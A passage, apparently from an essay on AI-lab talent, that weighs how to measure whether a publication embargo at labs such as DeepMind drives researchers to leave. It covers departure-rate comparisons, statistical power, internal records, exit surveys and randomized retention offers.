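| Lab without it, robotics | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

Departures rose by 6 points more in language models than in robotics at the lab with the embargo, and by 4 points more at the lab without one. The 4-point difference arose perhaps because everyone was bidding for language-model specialists. The embargo might explain the other 2 points at the lab that had it.

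A 2-point difference is far too small to detect this way. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could move the final figure by about 8 points in either direction. Narrowing that to 2 points would require about 8,000 people in each group, and Zeki found only 20,900 across all fields at ten companies. Departure counts could therefore reveal that a large number of researchers left over publishing, but they would miss a small, steady loss.

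DeepMind's own records would be more useful, because the lab knows which papers it blocked, delayed or only narrowly approved, and who resigned afterwards. It could compare resignations among researchers whose papers were similar but treated differently, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected authors at ICLR. But the papers DeepMind blocks are presumably those that make their authors most attractive to rivals, so these researchers might have left even if their papers had been published.

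Exit surveys could help if an outside organisation ran them and the company waived its non-disparagement terms. They should ask what would have made the person stay, since a long list of complaints doesn't show which one made them leave. People may not know the answer, especially after accepting a large offer.

Job offers that differ only in publication rights would be better evidence, because the researcher has to give something up. A lab could also test this with people who have just resigned. DeepMind, which offered Goldie more chips, could randomly offer some of them a large bonus to stay and others permission to publish a blocked paper. If as many people stayed for the paper as for a million dollars, the lab would have a good idea of what its embargo costs.
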